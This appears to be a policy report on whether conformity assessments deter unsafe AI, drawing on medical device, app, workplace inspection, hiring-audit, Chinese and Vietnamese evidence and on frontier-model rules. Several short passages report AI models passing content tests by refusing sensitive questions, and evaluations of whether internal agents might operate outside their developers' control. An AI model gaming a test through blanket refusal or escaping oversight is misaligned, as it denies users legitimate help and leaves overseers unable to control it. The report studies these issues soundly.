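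Much of the time it takes to certify a medical device in the EU may be spent on steps other than testing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, puts the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months. A substantial share of that is spent on the steps before the technical review and on issuing the certificate afterwards. These figures come from an industry survey with self-selected respondents, and some of them are inconsistent. Better figures should follow, because notified bodies must publish their own median times from January 2028.

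### Whether the missing products were worse

If strict approval had mainly kept out dangerous devices, injuries should have risen after the FDA relaxed it. Rogers counted reports of serious harm for device types that the FDA moved from Class III to the less strict Class II. Before the move, each type averaged one reported hospitalisation every four years. In the preferred comparison, that average rose by about three a year. Two other comparison groups give almost the same increase, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance.

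Rogers concludes that safety did not change consistently. This seems slightly too reassuring, because the three estimates agree closely. But reports also increase when more patients use a device, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on medical procedures, too few to correct for this. Strict approval may have prevented some injuries, or it may only have limited how many patients used the devices.

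In the EU, a notified body checks that a coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a blocked artery, is safe and performs as intended. In the United States, the FDA also requires proof that it is effective, which usually means a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2018), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stent use at 788 hospitals in the United States and five EU countries between 2004 and 2013.

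| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale at some point | 109 | 21 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 20% | 86% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 280 | 1,313 |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached the American market ten months later on average. European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from, and had them sooner, but knew less about them. When a stent on sale in Europe was also going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it rose and became steadier over about two years. Use of other stents didn't change in this way, although it had been just as unpredictable at the start. Grennan and Town infer that doctors learned from the trials and hardly at all from ordinary use, since nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

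They then modelled the market to estimate the best amount of testing. The EU would have gained most from 16 to 17 more months of trials, which would have raised the total value to patients and producers by 3% to 6%. Because Europe learns from American trials without paying for them, the realistic gain is about 1% to 3% and could be as low as zero. American policy was close to the best in the model. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Penn LDI's summary of the journal version, the final article also favours a process close to the FDA's.

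The model also predicts that with three extra months of trials, 46 new stents would enter the European market over ten years if makers dropped those that could not recover the cost of testing, compared with 78 if they dropped none. Patients would lose little at first, because the dropped stents would be worse on average. As trials became longer, makers would start to drop better stents too.

This is the clearest evidence that a costly check can remove worse products before better ones, but it comes from a simulation, and Grennan and Town infer a stent's quality largely from how often doctors choose it. They searched for unsafe stents on the European market and found none, so their results concern how well stents work, not whether stricter checks keep out dangerous ones. They also leave out projects that companies abandon early.

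A company drops a mediocre stent because it doesn't expect doctors to buy enough of them to cover the cost of the trial. This matters for AI because if buyers could not recognise a mediocre product, or did not care, the cost of testing would keep products with few customers off the market, whatever their quality.

#### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The evidence from software is less encouraging. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required app developers to get users' permission for many uses of their data and to let them see, correct and delete it, though no authority approves apps before release. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and find that new app launches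 fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduced the value users get from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit to privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the analysis, as first published, had no control group and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. This objection is serious because apps may have disappeared for other reasons. If Google had removed abandoned apps in the same months, for example, a simple count would wrongly include them among the exits caused by the law. Estimating how much of the fall in launches the law caused also requires a comparison with apps it did not affect, which are hard to find because developers all over the world sell to Europeans.

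Even a correct count of exits would not show whether the harmful apps left. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary by NBER, which issued the underlying paper, reports that European apps became less intrusive. That could happen because intrusive apps left or because they changed their practices. Suppose a store has 900 apps, of which 300 collect data they do not need. A year after the law, 600 apps remain and only 100 of them are intrusive. Perhaps 200 intrusive apps and 100 harmless ones left, in which case the law mostly removed bad products. Or perhaps the paperwork drove out the developers of 300 harmless apps, while 200 intrusive apps stayed and stopped collecting unneeded data, in which case the law removed only good products.

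Telling these apart requires measuring each product before the rules apply and following it afterwards. For hiring tools, this would mean testing a sample before December 2027. Otherwise nobody will know whether the tools that left the market were biased.

### What happened when the FDA dropped its review

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA moved many low-risk device types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I and so stopped reviewing them before sale. Rogers found that harm then fell, though it should have risen if the review had been keeping dangerous products off the market. Reported hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than the control groups suggest they would have been without the change. Deaths probably fell too, and more patents mentioned safety. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and prices for procedures that used the devices fell by roughly 30%.

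Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected makers of many Class II devices from lawsuits, and a maker lost this protection when its device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, increased their safety work more than small ones did. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I, most of which had no such protection to lose. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls after this move, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

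The size of the earlier improvement is doubtful. The preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 hospitalisations per device type a year, more than ten times the previous average of 0.14 for these types. The estimated fall can exceed that average only because reports about the comparison devices rose. The FDA's database began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first move, and Rogers accepts that this probably exaggerates the drop, though reports from other sources also fell. A Supreme Court decision that year weakened the legal protection of devices that stayed in Class II too, so it is hard to tell how much the change of class mattered.

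For all of these moves, the FDA picked device types that it already considered safe enough for lighter rules, and this is the most important limitation of the results. In 1998, for instance, one criterion was that nobody had reported a death in previous years. The results therefore do not show what would happen if a regulator stopped reviewing a risky or unfamiliar product.

Rogers also looked at how long each type of device had existed. Lighter rules tended to go with more severe harm for young types and less severe harm for old ones. The dividing line was at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and 63 years for moves from Class II to I. The first figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a straight line fitted to about 25 device types. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that nobody knows all the ways a new technology can fail, and testing before sale reveals some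 of them. After a few decades, engineers know most of these failures and have written standards to prevent them.

### Inspections of workplaces

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed an unusually fair test of whether they work. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. These figures imply that the average cost per injury was also about a fifth lower, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular.

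The researchers found no harm to the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This is encouraging, but a study of this size would miss small effects. For example, if about 20 uninspected firms (5%) and 24 inspected firms (6%) had closed, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out any care that uninspected firms took because they knew an inspector might visit. The 9% measures only the change after an inspection, so the full effect of having an inspection programme could be larger.

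An inspection takes some staff time, and a firm has to make changes only if its workplace is dangerous. Approval before sale requires every firm to pay millions before it earns anything. This difference probably helps explain why Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business, while expensive approval kept many device makers out of the market.

### Which findings apply to AI

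Four features seem to affect how well a check works: whether an outsider carries it out, whether people notice the harm, whether victims can make the company pay, and how fast the product changes. The table compares the earlier cases with the three AI examples. Its entries are rough judgments.

| | Outside check | Harm visible | Liability | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Before sale, for Classes II and III | Usually | Strong, unless approval protects the maker | Years |
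| California workplaces | During operation | Yes | Employers bear compensation costs | Slow |
| Android apps | None before release | Rarely | Weak | Weeks |
| Medical imaging module | Before sale | Often, but late | Strong | Months or years |
| Hiring tool | None scheduled | Rarely | Weak | Weeks or months |
| Shop emotion recognition | Before sale, if a notified body is needed | Rarely | Weak | Months |

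The device findings apply best to the imaging module, which is a medical device. Its maker can expect approval to be slow, and the AI requirements may deter some small competitors. Stern's results suggest that clear standards would reduce the delay. Rogers' argument for lighter rules does not yet apply, because software that learns to find tumours from scans is still new and can fail in unfamiliar ways.

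The improvement in safety that Rogers found after 1996 is unlikely to recur in Europe. It depended on companies losing protection from liability, and passing an assessment under the AI Act does not give them that protection. If the EU abolished the assessment, makers would face no more liability than before, and perhaps less, since patients could no longer cite a breach of the Act's requirements. The moves of 2015 are a better guide, and suggest that dropping a review does little harm when the products are simple and well understood.

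The hiring tool is much more like an app on all four features, so the law may reduce the number of tools without removing the worst ones. The reduction should be smaller than the one Janßen and colleagues reported, though, because many apps earn almost nothing and even a small cost can drive them off the market. Employers pay for hiring tools, so their developers can absorb higher costs. Internal control should also cost far less than FDA approval, so the huge effects on entry that Rogers found are unlikely here.

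The stent results don't apply well to the hiring tool. Doctors had good reason to prefer better stents, and published trials helped them identify them. Employers have less reason to avoid a tool that wrongly rejects suitable people, and under internal control they have only the provider's figures, not an independent trial.

Testing is worthwhile in Grennan and Town's model only if it is informative. Extra testing brought almost no benefit when they assumed that doctors learned a fifth as much per month from trials, or when they halved the initial uncertainty about quality. An AI test could easily be that uninformative if the provider chose the metric and pass mark. A 16-month trial would also make little sense for a tool that its provider retrains every month, because the provider would have replaced the tested version before the results came in.

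For fast-changing software, learning from use looks more promising. Grennan and Town estimate that if data from ordinary use were as informative as trial data and cost nothing extra, the total value of the stent market would rise by 15% to 18%, and longer trials would be unnecessary. Software can record its own use cheaply. But employers hold the data that would show whether a hiring tool is biased, so someone would have to make them share it.

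The California results could carry over to hiring tools if inspectors knew which tools to inspect and tested them well enough to find the faults. Workplace regulators can use injury figures to decide where to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a page about a later trial by the same researchers, describes a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. There is no equivalent rate for unfair rejections, so an authority would have to choose hiring tools at random or rely on complaints.

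Choosing at random would also let an authority learn whether inspections work. It could inspect 200 of 400 hiring tools, test all 400 for bias a year later, and compare the two groups. This would take far more staff than most authorities are likely to have, but even a smaller trial would be better evidence than anything available now.

The emotion-recognition system does not closely resemble any of these cases. A notified body may check it, but shoppers will not notice when the cameras misjudge them, and they would have little to sue for if they did. Medical device makers face pressure from regulators, doctors and courts, so the device studies cannot show how well an outside check works when it is almost the only pressure on a company. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a closer match, and they worked badly until the experimenters changed the auditors' incentives.

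## How AI developers have responded so far

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure how they change what developers build. Only indirect evidence exists on the four responses: adding safeguards, abandoning a project, avoiding the rules and complying only on paper. It comes from cost estimates, surveys, products that companies held back from the EU, and laws elsewhere that already require some kind of check on AI.

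### What compliance might cost

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs would be 5% to 9% of the system's value.

The study behind these figures, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company with 20 high-risk systems can spread this cost over all of them, unlike a start-up with one hiring tool. If that tool has few customers, the cost could matter more than the assessment itself.

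Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, used the CEPS figures to estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, published the paper. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied for CEPS in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misread their work. Their highest estimate, 17% of a system's cost, applied only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work, and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

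CEPS's argument is stronger, but its figures are guesses that predate the final law and its standards. They are also average costs per system, so they don't show how much it costs to make an unsafe system safe, which is what deterrence depends on.

### What companies said they would do

The German initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU in 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. About a third expected their systems to be classed as high-risk, whereas the Commission had expected this of 5% to 15% of AI applications. Half thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU.

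That 16% is about 18 companies, and it combines two different responses. Moving alone would achieve little, because the Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. The start-ups were also commenting on a draft that they wanted legislators to soften, and they risked nothing by saying they might leave. The survey did not establish whether the 18 had weaker safeguards than the rest.

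Some of the start-ups may have misjudged whether their systems are high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. This kind of uncertainty can lead a company to abandon a harmless project.

Confusion about the EU AI Act seems to have lasted. In a 2025 Strand Partners survey for Amazon Web Services, 68% of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. Amazon sells AI services and has an interest in lighter rules. A company that does not know what the law requires can hardly predict reliably how it will respond.

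Companies also had a fifth option: asking for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules a year later, probably more because the standards were late than because of lobbying. Companies that had already paid for safeguards gained less from the delay than those that had waited.

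### Products withheld from the EU

Several large companies have held AI products back from the EU and blamed European law, though in the best-known cases they blamed laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Launched in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | GDPR |
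| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence excluded EU companies and residents from September 2024 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |

Meta complained publicly about Europe's "unpredictable" regulation, but told reporters that its problem was using Europeans' data for training, which the GDPR governs. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their services to competitors, and argued that doing so could compromise users' privacy and security.

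Three of the four products were late rather than cancelled, and in one case the delay led to better safeguards. Ireland's data protection authority objected that Google had not given it enough information about Bard. Before the launch, Google improved its explanations to users and gave them more control over their data. No law required the authority's approval, but its objection worked much like a check before release.

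These cases are weak evidence about conformity assessment. A company arguing with regulators benefits from blaming them for a delay it might have wanted anyway. The products were also general assistants, not systems for listed uses such as recruitment. And the press notices when Apple withholds a feature, but not when a small firm drops a hiring tool.

### How employers avoided New York's audit law

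New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law makes the employer responsible for meeting these requirements, whereas the AI Act would put the duty on the firm that sells the tool.

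For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The missing audits may not mean that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool, and only the one that gave its score more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell which employers the law covers. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be 70% if 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but only 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term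 "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, had no such tool, or had decided that the law did not apply.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, although the city was not enforcing the law. So a legal duty can change behaviour even when the risk of punishment is low. Nobody knows whether the abandoned tools were more biased than those still in use, or than the recruiters who replaced them.

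The AI Act closes part of this gap, because a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk regardless of how much weight an employer gives the ranking. But a researcher who searched the EU database for a provider that denies its system has a listed use would face the same problem as the students in New York.

### What the published audits showed

The New York audits report impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

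Employers more likely published mainly the good results than used remarkably fair tools. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

Withholding an unfavorable audit can cost less than publishing it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing the audit could give rejected applicants evidence for a much larger discrimination claim. Under the AI Act, test results go into a confidential file, which removes this reason to hide them but also keeps applicants and researchers from seeing them.

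Even a complete set of audits would have shown little about whether the tools chose well. In the earlier hiring tool example, version A would have a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though it missed half of the suitable people with career breaks. Version B, which found suitable people equally well in both groups, would have a ratio of 0.74. If the groups were men and women, a New York audit would make version A look better.

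The city did little to find employers that ignored the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's website, the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The agency received two complaints in two years.

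The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

New York's experience with Local Law 144 is good evidence that a duty to test can produce little visible testing if companies decide for themselves whether the duty applies and the authority rarely checks. But an employer could publish a terrible result and still comply, so this experience is poor evidence about a regime in which a tool must pass.

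### Safeguards that Chinese developers added

China has the largest working system of checks before release. Its rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 and cover services that companies offer to the public, but not internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the regulator before release. This process is closer to licensing than to the AI Act's internal control.

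By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's filing process, 446 of them that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. China therefore checks the model as well as the application, which should make it harder for model developers to leave all the safety work to their customers.

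Companies have continued to launch new services despite the check. In Beijing, where officials give companies individual guidance, the average filing took two months by early 2026, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The main benchmark is a national standard in force since November 2025, which is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). It is formally voluntary, but companies in practice have to meet it to register a large model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Unlike most of the AI Act, it contains numbers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, lists these:

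- 31 categories of risk
- at least 2,000 test questions
- a list of at least 10,000 keywords
- a limit of 5% on illegal or harmful content in training data

Developers seem to have built their models to do what the test measures. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested Chinese and other models against China's content rules. Some scored well largely because they refused to answer sensitive or ambiguous questions. Others, generally newer ones, followed the rules and still gave useful answers. Chinese and other models behaved similarly on commercial topics but differed more on other topics, as one would expect if the rules had shaped the Chinese models.

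The easiest way for a model to pass a test for forbidden content is to refuse to answer. The standard's 2024 predecessor tried to prevent this by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. The AI Act's standards may need similar pairs of tests. For example, a hiring tool could shortlist nearly everyone to pass a test of whether it wrongly rejects applicants with career breaks.

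It is hard to say how much of this is deterrence. Chinese companies already faced strict controls on online content, so they might have built many of the same filters without the filing requirement. In its notice, the regulator counts only services that completed the process, not those that failed or never applied. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a model can pass and still be dangerous in other ways. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high-risk, partly because they could help amateurs write complete attack code.

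Many products also seem to have reached the market in breach of some rule. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two registers, though some of the 14,000 may have broken rules unrelated to filing. Some app stores now ask for a registration number before they list a new app. This is an easy way to catch companies that skip the process, because a store can check for a number without testing the app.

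### What makers of AI medical devices test

In the United States, most makers of AI medical devices only have to show substantial equivalence to an existing device. This does not require a trial on patients, and few makers seem to run one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three of these measured whether patients did better, for instance by living longer, and most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices, a group that would include software like the medical imaging module, had a registered trial.

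The number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers counted only registrations linked in the FDA's summaries, which may not mention every trial. Even so, the pattern fits their explanation. Investors reward start-ups for getting clearance, and insurers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit, so companies have little to gain from testing more than the FDA requires.

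Two studies tried to find out whether devices with less testing fail more often.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high | 7.8% recalled without a study, 2.6% with one |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by this route. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. The paper's estimates that allow for this are less dramatic, but the estimated risk is still highest in the first year. About 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within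 five.

The link between clinical evidence and recalls is weaker than it looks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of stand-alone software. Some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI. Among otherwise similar devices, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

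Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because somebody has to notice the fault. An overheating scanner is easier to notice than software that misses one tumour in 50. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They may rush their products, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also sell more units and have more customers who report problems.

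These studies suggest that makers provide little more evidence than a regulator demands. The studies cannot show how many bad devices the FDA's review discouraged.

### Vietnam's assessment before use

Vietnam has gone further than China towards the EU's method. Article 13 of its AI law, in force since March 2026, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service and again after significant changes, according to the government's translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Providers classify their own systems, as in the EU, but unlike in the EU, high-risk systems are subject to periodic inspections even when the provider did its own assessment.

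Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026 (LuatVietnam, *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). It has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. Six require an outside assessor, and for the other 40 the provider may assess the system itself or hire an assessor. None of the three example systems would match an entry, because the list omits recruitment tools, emotion recognition in shops and software that looks for tumours on scans.

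Many entries on the list apply only if no person approves the system's output. Software that grants loans, for example, is listed only if the loan is large enough and the software makes the final decision without a credit officer's independent approval. A bank could avoid the assessment by having an officer approve each loan. That would be a safeguard if the officer studied the applications, but not if the officer approved 100 an hour. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule out this way of avoiding assessment under the AI Act.

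A provider may also be able to choose between entries, because some robots could fit two of them. One entry allows self-assessment for surgical robots, including fully autonomous ones. The next requires an outside assessor for robots that treat a patient on a doctor's orders without confirmation of each adjustment.

Before release, the provider must notify Vietnam's science ministry of the system's classification through an online portal, which automatically issues an identification code. By early June 2026, the portal had not opened and there was no guidance on how to carry out an assessment, according to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

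Vietnam's law cannot yet provide evidence of deterrence. Although Article 13 requires the assessment before use, systems that start operating within six months of 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Older systems have the same deadline, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Unlike the EU, Vietnam does not permanently exempt older systems, so a provider that releases early gains a few months at most. The first deadline falls nine months before the EU's rules for hiring tools begin, but it will mostly show how makers of transport systems respond.

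## Whether the method can reach developers of the most advanced AI

The AI Act requires no conformity assessment of a general-purpose AI model, however capable. If the hiring firm builds its tool on such a model, the firm assesses the tool, but nobody has to certify that the model would refuse to help a criminal attack a hospital's network, or that its developer can keep thieves from copying it.

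This is partly because product-safety law has assessors check a product against the risks of its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Timing also mattered. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and negotiations were well under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for models because they feared they would harm European developers. The legislators compromised by putting models in a separate chapter, with duties that the AI Office supervises but no certificate or CE marking.

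### What providers of these models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation and informing the companies that build on the model. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the provider must:

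- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its infrastructure against attack

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. They must write a safety framework, test the model against it, and send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

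A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it defines "acceptable" itself. In that respect the Code resembles internal control. The Code is stricter in other respects, since under internal control the hiring firm sends its documentation to nobody and needs no outside evaluator.

A provider that follows the Code can cite this as evidence of compliance, but it does not gain a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard would give that presumption, and none existed for these models in late 2026. A company that chooses not to sign the Code, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

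The AI Office does not approve the report before release, and the Commission's powers to fine providers and to restrict or recall a model apply mainly after release. Any check the Commission arranges before release under Article 75(1e) covers a system built on the model, not the model itself.

### Training and internal use

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it as a coding agent from April, and releases it in October. A check in September would come after five months in which someone could have stolen the model, or the model could have put faults into the company's software.

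METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before then. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's research body the AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that risks are emerging during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Testing itself can also go wrong, as it did in a recent incident with an AI agent during AISI's own tests.

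The EU's rules only partly cover this period. The Code asks signatories to assess risks while they develop a model they intend to release. The rules probably impose no duties on a company that never puts its model on the market and uses it only for internal work that does not affect outsiders' rights.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally, in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined how likely such agents were to start operating outside the company's control. No law required the companies to give METR this access, so any of them could have refused.

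### The nearest substitutes

Three American states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models. Companies also have their own safety frameworks, and some politicians have proposed licences.

| | Who checks | When | Against what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Provider, supervised by the AI Office | Before and after release | The Act's duties, often through the Code | Nobody in advance; the Commission afterwards |
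| California's SB 53 | Developer | At release; periodically for internal use | Its own published framework | Only the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | From January 2027 | Its own published framework | Only the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer and an independent auditor | Audits every year from 2028 | Mainly the developer's framework | Only the developer |
| Company frameworks | Developer, sometimes with invited evaluators | When the company chooses | Its own thresholds | Only the developer |
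| Licensing proposals | Public agency | Before release or training | The agency's criteria | The agency |

California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. If they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, they must send the state summaries of those assessments. This is the clearest attempt in any of the three laws to reach models before release, but the state only receives the summary and can't order the company to stop.

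The New York law shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

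Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These are the closest American equivalent to a notified body's periodic audits, but a developer that releases a model every few months could release several between audits.

All three laws rely heavily on frameworks that the developers write. If a state can punish a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's critics accuse it of something like this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. He complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also complained about a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which had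 no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons.

Under a licence, the developer would no longer make the decision. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for such an agency that September. A narrower bill they introduced in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in 2026 also dealt with blocking models, but Calvin objected that it set an extremely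 high bar for the government to do so and would override significant parts of state law.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside checks that stops short of licensing. Under its definition of an audit, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and compares its practices with relevant standards.

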